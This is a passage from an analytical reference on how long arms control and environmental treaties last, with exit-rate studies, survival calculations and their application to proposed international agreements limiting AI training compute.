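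Substitutes and public concern probably explain most of the early cuts in rich countries. The treaty's design better explains why developing countries joined, why the limits kept tightening, and why Russia stayed after missing its deadline. These causes are hard to separate because each helped the others. For instance, the treaty's fund for developing countries would have cost donors far more if substitutes had stayed expensive.

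### Comparison with weapons and industry

The protocol is a weak guide to how long military restraint can last, mainly because cheating on CFCs threatens nobody's security. The illegal CFC-11 amounted to about 4% of the gas's peak emissions in the 1980s and did correspondingly little harm, which every country shared. Other governments could wait for China to find the factories. A secret force of missiles could give one country an advantage over its rivals, who would have much more reason to respond quickly or leave the treaty.

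Weapons also lack good substitutes. Refrigerators work with a different gas, but a country that gives up warheads cannot replace them with something harmless that deters its rival equally well. A trade ban would also have little effect on a major power that builds its own weapons.

The protocol is more relevant to limits on commercial products, especially products that are made by a few companies, cross borders, and have substitutes. For such products, governments can set an early limit, tighten it as alternatives improve, pay poorer countries to comply, and use access to trade to keep members in. Finke sees a partial resemblance to AI, because limiting AI could also mean giving up short-term economic gains.

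CFCs were unusually easy to monitor, even for an industrial product. They mix throughout the atmosphere and stay there for decades, so a station thousands of kilometres away can detect a large violation. Governments limiting a product that leaves no such trace would need another way to find hidden production.

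## Studies that compare many treaties

Six treaties are too few to show which features make restraint last, because almost any difference between the three that lasted and the other three could be a coincidence. Researchers have therefore compared larger sets, with some studying between 20 and 130 arms control agreements and others counting exits from thousands of treaties on subjects from taxation to human rights. The larger counts give more reliable exit rates, but most of the treaties in them have nothing to do with weapons.

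### How often countries leave treaties

Countries seldom leave multilateral treaties. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from such treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals equalled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point. That works out to a chance of roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year that a given country will leave a given treaty.

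Many of those withdrawals were routine. Countries sometimes leave old treaties that no longer serve a purpose, and some labour and shipping agreements require a country to leave the earlier version when it joins a new one.

Helfer also found that only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war. Older treaties have had longer to lose members, so the low share among newer ones does not show that they are more durable. Helfer suggests that treaties may have an average "shelf life", after which members start to leave.

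In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) used UN treaty records to study unilateral exits, in which one country leaves a treaty while the others remain bound. Countries withdrew 1,430 times from 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, and Schmidt classified 572 of these exits as unilateral. The table shows how often treaties on each subject had a first unilateral exit. Some treaties cover more than one subject, so they appear more than once.

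| Subject | Treaties | First unilateral exits | Exits as a share of treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19.4% |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 11.5% |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 8.6% |
| Security | 244 | 9 | 3.7% |

By this measure, security treaties were the least likely to lose a member. But Helfer and Schmidt both left out treaties between two countries, partly because the records often do not show which side ended them. Most agreements between Washington and Moscow are therefore missing. The counts also miss any country that stops obeying a treaty without formally leaving it.

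Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* included two-country agreements, but only those of the United States. The study used the State Department's annual list of treaties in force to track 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list, whether it had expired or one side had left.

About 20% of the agreements had ended. Dividing those endings by the study's 129,518 yearly records gives a hazard rate of about 1.2% a year. If that rate were constant, agreements would last about 80 years on average, but those that ended had lasted only 7.3 years on average. The two averages differ so much because of right-censoring: four-fifths of the agreements were still running, so their full lifespans were not yet known.

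The United States has two main ways to make a binding international agreement. A treaty in the strict American sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement can be based on a simple majority vote in both houses of Congress, an earlier law or the president's own powers. Only 5% of the agreements Nyarko studied were treaties, and they lasted longer. A typical treaty had about a 14% chance of ending during the study's three decades, compared with 40% for a typical executive agreement.

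Nyarko explains the gap between treaties and executive agreements by arguing that a president will go through a difficult Senate vote only for a promise the government means to keep. The gap was slightly wider when the president had less support in the Senate, which fits this explanation, though Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary. Presidents may also choose treaties for arrangements they already expect to last. Nyarko adjusted for subject, partner country and president, but agreements on the same subject can still differ in ways the data do not record.

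The result is a weak guide to arms control because only 1% of the defence agreements were treaties. Presidents also withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, even though the Senate had approved both.

The table compares these rates with the rate for the six American treaties with Moscow on missiles and missile defence. The separate rates for treaties and executive agreements are rough conversions of Nyarko's thirty-year figures.

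| What is counted | Rate of ending or exit |
|---|---|
| One country's membership of a multilateral treaty, 1945 to 2004 | 0.1% to 0.3% a year |
| A typical American treaty | About 0.5% a year |
| All American agreements signed from 1982 to 2012 | About 1.2% a year |
| A typical American executive agreement | About 1.7% a year |
| The six American treaties with Moscow, 1972 to 2026 | 5.8% a year |

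The treaties with Moscow ended almost five times as often as American agreements in general. Six endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and some of those treaties were replaced. Still, forecasts for treaties between military rivals would probably be much too optimistic if they used the general rate.

### Verification and long life

Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, compared 29 arms control agreements that had taken effect since 1945. An agreement counted as "long" if it had lasted more than 24 years. Budlong also recorded whether each agreement had a nuclear-armed member, verification, a body or formal process for settling disputes, and a promise to transfer technology.

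The study used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small samples that looks for combinations of features associated with an outcome. It found that agreements needed a nuclear-armed member and no technology transfer to last a long time. A way to settle disputes and, surprisingly, a lack of verification were also associated with lasting longer.

Some of these results reflect how little the agreements vary. Twenty-three of the 29 had a nuclear-armed member, and only two involved technology transfers. The 17 agreements without verification included the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, voluntary groups that coordinate controls on nuclear exports. These two groups had lasted 47 and 46 years, but neither is a restraint treaty, because their rules are not legally binding.

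A more serious problem is how Budlong measured longevity. The study treated replaced agreements as still in force, so START I and the SALT I interim agreement counted as long-lived even though they ran for only fifteen and five years. Young agreements counted as short-lived even if they showed no sign of ending, and Budlong acknowledges that without them there would have been no short-lived agreements to compare. The study therefore mostly compares older surviving agreements with younger ones, which cannot explain why agreements end. Budlong suggests that future studies use a hazard model, which would count both groups properly.

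Better measurement might not remove the link between verification and shorter life. START I and SALT I both had verification by Budlong's definition, which includes monitoring by satellite, so counting them as short-lived would strengthen the link. But the link would still not show that verification makes treaties end sooner. Most of the verified agreements were between Washington and Moscow, which distrusted each other and were limiting weapons they valued, and verified treaties may end sooner for those reasons.

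How long a treaty lasts is also a separate question from how well its members comply. Budlong reports that an earlier study by Andrew Reddie found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most intrusive inspections. Intrusive inspections may uncover more breaches, or governments may demand such inspections when they already expect cheating.

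Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a larger database of arms control agreements, described in its *AMC Data*. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. Agreements at the highest level let an independent body check compliance. Those at the next level rely on countries' own reports, and those below that only let members raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight.

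Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The timing fits their conclusion, because the end of the Cold War briefly made Washington and Moscow more willing to admit each other's inspectors. But there was also less left to negotiate after the 1990s, since START I and the ban on chemical weapons already had inspection systems.

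Wan and colleagues call agreements without oversight fragile, but they counted agreements and did not measure how long they lasted. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear counterexample, at least in the sense that it has legally stayed in force without such oversight. The study was also done quickly, as part of a two-day research event. It lists the SALT agreements among those with independent verification, although SALT I had no on-site inspections.

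Drawing that line is partly a matter of judgement. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from the same database on six features, including how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. The paper's online tool lets users choose how much weight to give each feature, and the ranking of the treaties changes with those weights.

### Rivals and the kind of limit

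*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) examines which agreements between adversaries succeed. It covers 22 agreements since 1919 that limited conventional forces in Europe, including the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the INF Treaty, which banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. Lippert scored each agreement from 0 to 1, based on how long it lasted, whether it was still operating, and whether its members went to war and why. Thirteen counted as full successes, five as partial successes and four as failures.

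Fifteen of the agreements involved rival great powers. Grouping these fifteen by type gives a clear pattern.

| Agreements involving rival great powers | Number | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime limits on national forces | 5 | 0 |
| Peacetime demilitarisation of islands and straits | 4 | 4 |
| Peace settlements and ceasefires | 6 | 4 |

The five peacetime limits on national forces were the Washington treaty, the London naval treaties, a 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany, the INF Treaty, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The INF Treaty did best, with a score of 0.6.

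Lippert's explanation is that such limits stay fixed while the military balance changes. The CFE Treaty, for example, set equal limits for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved and several of its members joined NATO, so the limits would have stopped looking balanced even if every country had complied. Japan had a similar complaint about the Washington treaty, because by 1934 it no longer thought the ratio it had accepted in 1922 was fair.

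A country gives up much less when it demilitarises an island. Finland's Åland Islands and Norway's Spitsbergen matter mainly because a rival might use them, and a government that keeps its troops away can still build as many weapons as it likes elsewhere. The Antarctic Treaty is outside Lippert's sample but fits the same pattern. These successes offer little reassurance to anyone worried about the weapons themselves, because the treaties do not limit the size of the armed forces.

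Lippert also expected agreements between rivals to do better if an outside body, such as the UN, carried them out. The sample cannot be used to test this for peacetime limits on national forces, because none of the five gave an outside body a significant role. Such a body might have helped, but great powers may be unwilling to accept one.

Some of the scores are disputable. Lippert counts the 1923 agreement on the Turkish straits as a full success, although another agreement replaced it in 1936, and counts the replacement as a second success. The ceasefires in Kosovo and Georgia succeeded and the one in eastern Ukraine failed, although all three had identical features in the analysis. Lippert suggests that Russia cared more about Ukraine, a difference the analysis did not include. With only 22 agreements, changing a few scores could change the results.

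Domestic politics also puts treaties at risk. Between 1963 and 2021 the United States made 24 major decisions to join, reject, renew or leave arms control treaties. In nine, it either refused to commit or withdrew. Only one of the nine, the failure to ratify SALT II, came before the end of the Cold War. Republican presidents made all three withdrawals from treaties in force: the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies.

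Conservative opponents of arms control were strong in the Senate when Donald Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties, but weaker when George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2001. Bush signed the Moscow Treaty with Russia only months later. Democratic presidents also failed to win approval for treaties that critics considered one-sided, such as the ban on all nuclear tests, which the Senate rejected in 1999.

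Party politics therefore helps explain the American record but does not reliably predict a particular withdrawal. A count of decisions also leaves out the years in which the United States stayed in its treaties, so it cannot give a yearly rate of withdrawal.

### What leaving costs

A country that leaves a treaty may find it harder to make agreements later. Schmidt tested this by comparing the treaty's remaining members with similar countries that had never belonged to it. Schmidt counted how often each group joined other treaties that the departing country already belonged to.

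Over the seven years from the exit, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer such treaties relative to the other group. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, that meant about 339 new ratifications instead of 368. Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that governments react more to a broken promise made to them than to a country's general reputation.

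Exits that drew more public attention had larger effects, and leaving a security or economic treaty also harmed cooperation on other subjects. The security result is less certain because it rests on only nine first exits. Schmidt supplemented it with the case of France, which left NATO's agreement on the status of allied troops in 1966. France's allies knew it intended to leave but still reacted angrily.

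A loss of about 8% matters, but it probably wouldn't decide whether a government leaves a treaty. A government that believes a treaty endangers its security will seldom stay just to make it easier to join other treaties. However, the average includes many exits of little political importance, so the loss from leaving a major arms treaty could be considerably larger.

A country's exit can sometimes improve the treaty it leaves. Schmidt finds that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform that treaty but makes other treaties harder to reform, because it damages relations among the governments involved.

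International organisations also tend to survive departures. Across 493 organisations, countries withdrew only about 200 times in the seven decades after 1945. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals in general did not cause an organisation to end, though losing a founding member could hasten its end. The departure of an economically powerful member seemed to help the organisation survive, often because the organisation reformed or the member returned. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier version of the research covering 1815 to 2014, reports that the risk of an organisation ending rises as a larger share of its members leaves.

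The comparison with arms control is limited. An organisation has a staff and usually does several jobs, some of which it can continue without a powerful member. An arms treaty usually has only one job, and it loses most of its value if the country it was meant to restrain leaves.

The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases since 1945, or about two a year, in which the United States left or reduced its support for international bodies and agreements. Recent departures include technical bodies as well as political ones. The Nation (2026) describes American withdrawals from an agreement against piracy in Asia and from groups that publish data on cotton, lead and zinc. Few of these cases involve limits on weapons, so they are better evidence of how readily the United States leaves agreements than of how long arms treaties last.

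### Exits since 2020

The large treaty counts stop between 2004 and 2012, so they miss a recent run of exits from security treaties.

The CFE Treaty capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe. Governments negotiated an updated version in 1999 to reflect the end of the Warsaw Pact, but it never took effect. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023. NATO members that belonged to the treaty then suspended their own obligations.

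The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It did not limit weapons, but it helped countries without advanced satellites see what their neighbours were doing. The United States left in November 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights, although American politicians disagreed about whether the violations justified leaving. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force for the other members, but they can no longer use it to observe Russia.

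The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they wanted mines to defend against a possible invasion. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while it was at war, so it announced a suspension, which the treaty does not allow.

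The Mine Ban Treaty kept all its members for more than 26 years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed how Russia's neighbours judged the risk, and five of them then left within a few months of each other. These exits were not independent, because all five faced the same threat and each departure made the next easier to defend. Most of the other members face no similar threat and have stayed.

Lithuania left the 2008 ban on cluster munitions in March 2025. The ban is one of four security treaties that lost their first member between late 2020 and the end of 2025. Schmidt found nine such first exits between 1945 and 2010. The comparison is rough because Schmidt might have classified some of the recent cases differently, but rates from the older data probably understate the present risk of withdrawal, at least for treaties that affect Russia and its neighbours.

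### The claim that arms control between rivals must fail

David Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, is much more pessimistic in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) than the exit rates suggest. He argues that agreements need a shared goal, and that the United States does not have one with Russia or China because it wants to preserve the present international order and they want to replace it. In his view, their military build-ups serve that aim, so they will not accept limits that would get in the way. If they do sign an agreement, he expects them to cheat or use it to gain an advantage.

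Trachtenberg supports this with the Soviet missile build-up after the ABM Treaty and a long list of Soviet and Russian violations. The essay also quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control works best when countries need it least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but it has no reason to want them. Trachtenberg objects to expecting useful limits from talks with Moscow and Beijing, not to holding the talks.

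Lippert's data do not support the broad claim, because eight of the fifteen agreements involving great-power rivals were full successes. But Trachtenberg is mainly concerned with limits on the weapons that rivals value most, and the record on those limits largely supports the claim. None of the five peacetime limits on national forces in Lippert's data was a full success, and the American treaties with Moscow on missiles and missile defence have all ended.

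Whether a treaty failed depends on the definition of failure. The INF Treaty failed if a treaty has to last forever, but it mostly succeeded if a treaty only has to leave both sides better off for a few decades. Russia probably cheated in the treaty's later years, but by then both sides had destroyed the missiles they had declared.

The INF Treaty is also evidence against the idea that rivals need the same general goals. Washington and Moscow disagreed about Europe's political future in the 1980s, but both could gain from removing missiles that might reach their targets within minutes. Trachtenberg could reasonably object that Mikhail Gorbachev was an unusually cooperative Soviet leader, but then the success of arms control would depend on who is in power, which is a much weaker claim than that it must fail.

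The evidence on cheating is stronger. The Krasnoyarsk radar, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the 9M729 missile were serious breaches, and a government negotiating with Moscow should expect more cheating. But Russian cheating does not explain why every treaty ended. Russia was obeying the ABM Treaty when the United States left it, and New START expired after the longest term its text allowed.

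Gray's remark is harder to test because there is no good comparison group. Lippert studied only agreements between adversaries, and friendly countries seldom sign treaties to limit one another's weapons. Even if friends would keep such treaties more faithfully, treaties between rivals could still be useful.

The large counts of treaty exits cannot settle the argument either, because their low exit rates come mostly from treaties with many members, which often require little of the countries that join. Trachtenberg's claim about China is also largely untested, since no treaty has capped the size of China's nuclear arsenal.

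## Calculating a base rate from the record

The studies of arms control agreements do not estimate how often such treaties end, so the rates below are this reference's own calculations from the treaties' dates. They measure legal life up to December 2026 unless compliance life is specified.

### The rate for the six main treaties

Of the six treaties with the best-documented histories, the Washington, ABM and INF treaties have ended, while the Montreal Protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Antarctic Treaty are still in force. Their years in force, in that order, give this hazard rate:

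3 endings ÷ (13.4 + 29.7 + 31.2 + 37.9 + 51.7 + 65.5) years = 3 ÷ 229.4 = 1.3% per year

If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the chance that a treaty lasts *t* years is e^(−*ht*). At 1.3% a year, a treaty has an 88% chance of lasting ten years and a 77% chance of lasting twenty. The median life, by which half of such treaties would have ended, is 0.693 ÷ *h*, or about 53 years.

Three endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.8% a year, which corresponds to median treaty lives of about 260 years down to 18 years. At 0.3%, we would expect fewer than one ending in 229 treaty-years, so three or more would be surprising. At 3.8%, we would expect almost nine, so three or fewer would be equally surprising. The limits are approximate because, as PTC's *Confidence Intervals*, a software company's help page, explains, such an interval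 is exact only if a new unit immediately replaces each one that fails.

Removing the Antarctic Treaty alone raises the rate from 1.3% to 1.8% a year and lowers the median to 38 years. The 1.3% rate is close to the 1.2% for American agreements in Nyarko's data, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak confirmation.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates survival without assuming a constant hazard rate. *Duane plots*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the steps. For each age at which a treaty ended, we count the treaties that had reached that age and calculate the share that survived past it. We then multiply the shares together.

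| Treaty that ended | Age at ending (years) | Treaties that reached that age | Share that survived | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 13.4 | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| ABM Treaty | 29.7 | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| INF Treaty | 31.2 | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |

The estimate reaches 50% at 31 years and stays there, because no treaty in the group has ended at a greater age. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, says the median is "not clearly defined" when the curve is flat at 50%. R Documentation's *Quantiles from a survfit object* describes a common solution, which is to take the midpoint of the flat stretch. That midpoint can't be calculated here, because the end of the stretch depends on when one of the three surviving treaties ends. The safest reading is that the median is at least 31 years.

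The constant-rate method gives 53 years because it spreads the three endings evenly over the whole record. All three treaties that ended did so within their first 31 years. The six treaties spent a combined 168 years in force during that early period, so its rate is 1.8% a year. The three surviving treaties then added 61 years without an ending, which lowers the overall rate to 1.3%.

Six treaties are too few to show whether the risk of ending falls once a treaty is about thirty years old. At a constant 1.3% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing no endings in those 61 treaty-years. NIST warns that the Kaplan–Meier method generally needs a lot of data. The 50% here means only that three of the six treaties lasted beyond 31 years, and the 95% range for that share is 12% to 88%.

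### Arms limits among a few great powers

The Washington, ABM and INF treaties limited the weapons of a few great powers. So did New START, which lasted 15 years.

4 endings ÷ (13.4 + 29.7 + 31.2 + 15.0) years = 4 ÷ 89.3 = 4.5% per year

At this rate, the median treaty lasts about 15 years. A treaty has a 64% chance of lasting ten years and a 41% chance of lasting twenty. The 95% range for the rate is 1.2% to 9.8% a year, so the median could be from 7 to 57 years.

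For a new limit on weapons that military rivals value, 4.5% is a better starting point than 1.3%, because the lower figure depends on 155 years of survival by treaties that restricted such rivals much less. But the four treaties were not chosen at random, and all of them had ended before anyone made this calculation.

### The rate of serious breaches

The same calculation works for compliance life, though the dates are much less certain. The table uses the date of each treaty's first known serious breach.

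| Treaty | First serious breach | Compliance life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Italy started the oversized *Littorio* battleships, 1934 | 11 |
| ABM Treaty | Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, cited by Reagan by 1985 | 13 at most |
| INF Treaty | Russia's 9M729 missile, about 2005 | 17 |
| New START | Russia suspended its participation, 2023 | 12 |
| BWC | Soviet weapons programme, from the first day | 0 |
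| Montreal Protocol | Illegal CFC-11 production in China, about 2012 | 24 |
| Antarctic Treaty | None known | 65.5 so far |

Excluding New START, the six main treaties had five serious breaches in about 130 treaty-years, or 3.8% a year, with a median of 18 years to a serious breach. Serious breaches were about three times as frequent as endings. If the illegal CFC-11 is not counted as a serious breach, the rate falls to 2.8%. If Russia's missed deadline for ending CFC production is counted in its place, the rate rises to 4.4%.

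For the four great-power arms limits, the rate is four breaches in 53 treaty-years, or 7.5% a year. This implies a median of nine years before a breach, but each treaty lasted 11 to 17 years before a known serious breach. For this group, that range is more informative than the rate.

The BWC does not fit a yearly rate either, because it adds a breach to the calculation but no years of compliance. A forecast of compliance should include a separate estimate of the chance that a party never intends to comply. If any breaches remain undiscovered, the true rates are higher than the calculated ones.

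### How the choice of treaties changes the result

Three of the six main treaties had ended, which is why the Kaplan–Meier estimate settled at 50%. All six are famous, and people tend to remember treaties that failed dramatically or succeeded unusually well. Including one forgotten failure would have changed the estimate.

A longer list has its own bias, because lists made for today's officials will often omit treaties that no longer matter, which makes treaties look more durable than they are. The Congressional Research Service's September 2025 table of selected treaties includes 18 that have taken effect. If we count in whole calendar years and treat the CFE Treaty as over when Russia left in 2023, four of them ended in 709 treaty-years, or 0.6% a year. But the table leaves out SALT I, START I and the Moscow Treaty, all of which have ended. Adding these three raises the rate to just under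 1%.

Thirteen of the 18 treaties are open to nearly every state. None has ended in 578 treaty-years, so the rate at which they end is probably below 0.5% a year. The 1925 Geneva Protocol accounts for 98 of those years. The low rate is not very reassuring, because an open treaty can remain in force after the state whose restraint mattered most has left. For these treaties, forecasting whether an important member will leave is more useful than forecasting whether the treaty will end.

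The great-power group has the opposite bias. A fuller list would include the 1930 London Naval Treaty (which lasted about six years), SALT I, START I and the Moscow Treaty. Adding them gives eight endings in 123 treaty-years, or 6.5% a year. The table compares these groups, assuming each has a constant rate.

| Treaties counted | Treaty-years | Endings | Hazard rate | Median life (years) | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
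|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service's 18 | 709 | 4 | 0.6% | 123 | 95% | 89% |
| The same 18 plus three that ended | 737 | 7 | 1.0% | 73 | 91% | 83% |
| Six main treaties | 229 | 3 | 1.3% | 53 | 88% | 77% |
| Four great-power arms limits | 89 | 4 | 4.5% | 15 | 64% | 41% |
| Eight great-power arms limits | 123 | 8 | 6.5% | 11 | 52% | 27% |

Even the list of eight depends on several judgements. If we count START I and the Moscow Treaty as unfinished when New START replaced them, the rate for the eight falls to 4.9%.

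The American–Soviet treaty on the size of underground nuclear tests, in force since 1990, could also belong on the list. Including it would lower the rate from 6.5% to 5.0%, and making both changes would lower it to 3.8%. The list also leaves out the short-lived 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany, which would raise the rate. A range of roughly 4% to 6.5% is therefore better than a single figure, even before allowing for the small number of cases.

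### Choosing a group before knowing the outcome

Comparing the four great-power arms limits with the three main surviving treaties is biased, because the second group includes only treaties that survived. If both groups had the same hazard rate, there would be only about a 2% chance that all four endings would fall in the great-power group. That would be strong evidence that limits between rivals end sooner only if someone had formed the groups before knowing which treaties would end.

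A fairer comparison uses features that an observer could have seen when governments signed the treaty, such as the number of parties, whether they were military rivals, whether the treaty had an end date, and whether it allowed inspections. How much a government valued a weapon is harder to use, because observers can misjudge it. In 1972 many observers could have concluded that the great powers had little interest in biological weapons, and they would have been wrong about the Soviet Union.

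Narrowing the group makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Finke thinks START I may be the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. The treaty lasted its full fifteen years, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often similar treaties end early.

A forecaster could instead combine a narrow group with a broad one using Bayesian estimation, which NIST describes as starting with earlier evidence and then adding new data. Suppose we give the 1.2% starting rate for American agreements the weight of one ending in 83 treaty-years. Adding the four great-power arms limits gives five endings in about 173 treaty-years, or 2.9% a year, with a median treaty life of 24 years. If we gave the starting rate three times as much weight, the result would be 2.1% a year.

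NIST cautions that there is no single correct way to choose the starting information. American tax and extradition agreements are so unlike missile treaties that they deserve little weight, and the result should stay close to the rate for the great-power group.

### Fixed terms and changing risks

A constant rate describes treaties with end dates poorly. At 4.5% a year, a great-power arms limit has a 64% chance of lasting ten years, and there was only about a 9% chance that all four in the smaller group would last more than thirteen, as they did. New START had a ten-year term, and the Washington treaty could not lawfully end before December 31, 1936, so their texts partly explain the low early risk.

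Six of the eight great-power arms limits had end dates or minimum terms. They were in force for a combined 62 years, and no government withdrew before the term was over. The other two, the ABM and INF treaties, had no end dates, and both ended when the United States withdrew. That is two withdrawals in a combined 61 years, or 3.3% a year. This suggests that governments prefer to wait for a treaty to expire when they can. The evidence is weak, though, because even if the yearly risk of withdrawal were the same for both groups, there would be about a one in four chance that both withdrawals would fall in the group without end dates.

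For a fixed-term treaty, it is better to estimate separately the chance of an early exit and the chance that binding limits continue after the term. Great powers have reached the end of such a term five times, in 1936, 1977, 2009, 2021 and 2026, counting the two naval treaties together. Binding limits continued for all the parties without a gap only in 2021, when the United States and Russia extended New START. After the 2009 expiry, the gap lasted fourteen months.

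The risk may also rise as a treaty with no end date ages. NIST advises engineers not to use a constant failure rate for parts that wear out, and limits on weapons can similarly weaken as the military balance changes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause in AI development would face a related problem, because growing computing power would let a cheater catch up sooner each year.

The risk could instead appear to fall with age. If some treaties are more fragile than others, the fragile ones will tend to end first, and the hazard rate for the remaining treaties would then decline even if no individual treaty had become safer. The record is too short to distinguish this effect from wear.

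### Endings that happen together

The calculations treat each ending as a separate event, but one political change can end several treaties. The limits in the Washington and London naval treaties lapsed on the same day in 1936. More recently, worsening relations between Russia and the West contributed to the end of the INF Treaty and New START, and to withdrawals from the Open Skies and CFE treaties.

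Related treaty endings provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true uncertainty is greater than the 95% ranges suggest, and a forecast based on a calm period can be far off.

For example, by the end of 2000 the American treaties with Moscow on missiles and missile defence had been in force for a total of 52 treaty-years, and one of them, SALT I, had ended. That is a rate of 1.9% a year. From then until February 2026, the remaining treaties and those that followed were in force for another 52 treaty-years. At the earlier rate we would expect one ending in that time, but there were five.

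Part of this error was avoidable, since START I was already due in 2000 to expire in 2009. New START later replaced START I and the Moscow Treaty, which leaves three endings without a replacement. That is still more than the forecast implied, and expiry dates would not have helped anyone predict the withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties.

### Treaties that never took effect

All these rates cover only treaties that entered into force, so they leave out agreements that failed earlier. Budlong started with a dataset of 48 arms control agreements proposed since 1945, of which only 29, or 60%, had taken effect. That share may be slightly high, because Budlong counts talks on a complete nuclear test ban as in force since 1997. The Congressional Research Service lists the 1996 test ban treaty as still not in force.

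If a proposed limit between great powers has a 60% chance of taking effect, and then a 64% chance of lasting ten years, its chance of doing both is about 39%. This figure is rough because many of the 48 agreements did not involve rivals. A treaty that governments have already signed should have a better chance of taking effect than a proposal.

These rates also leave out negotiations that never produced a treaty, such as the 1927 Geneva naval talks, which ended without an agreement on cruisers. Governments that reach an agreement are probably more willing than average to restrain themselves, so a rate based on their treaties will be too optimistic for governments that have not yet agreed to anything.

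## Applying the record to agreements on AI

Limits on the weapons of a few great powers have ended at a rate of about 4.5% a year. An AI restraint agreement could be more or less durable, depending on its terms and on how AI differs from battleships and missiles.

### What the proposals assume about duration

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and require approval for runs above 10²².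 The ban is strict enough to cover the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored buildings.

The draft has no end date. Its limits would stay until conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They also doubt that AI systems could soon do the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak or untrustworthy.

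Finke recommends a much shorter agreement, under which NATO members and China would cap training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

| Term | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
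| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| Duties before leaving | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None specified |
| Review | Conference every three years | New organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap |

Finke bases the four months on data centre construction times. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members would need time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is a weak precedent, because it lasted only 13 years and ended after one power gave notice.

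The twelve-month rule in the longer draft is unusual because a state would have to give up its chips before leaving. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could still act against it, with cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues say the duties on a leaving state go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. These duties are therefore untested, and a government that thought its survival was at stake would probably break the agreement and keep its chips.

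Stronger measures would work without the leaving state's cooperation. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. These could make leaving nearly pointless. But they would also let a rival disable a country's computing in an unrelated crisis, so governments might refuse them.

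The weakness of a short fixed term is that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last years preparing to expand, and lobbyists can focus their efforts on the expiry date. An agreement that lasts until a condition is met avoids the fixed date, but someone has to judge when the condition has been met. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. AI developers would agree not to cross common capability limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone.

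### What governments have agreed by late 2026

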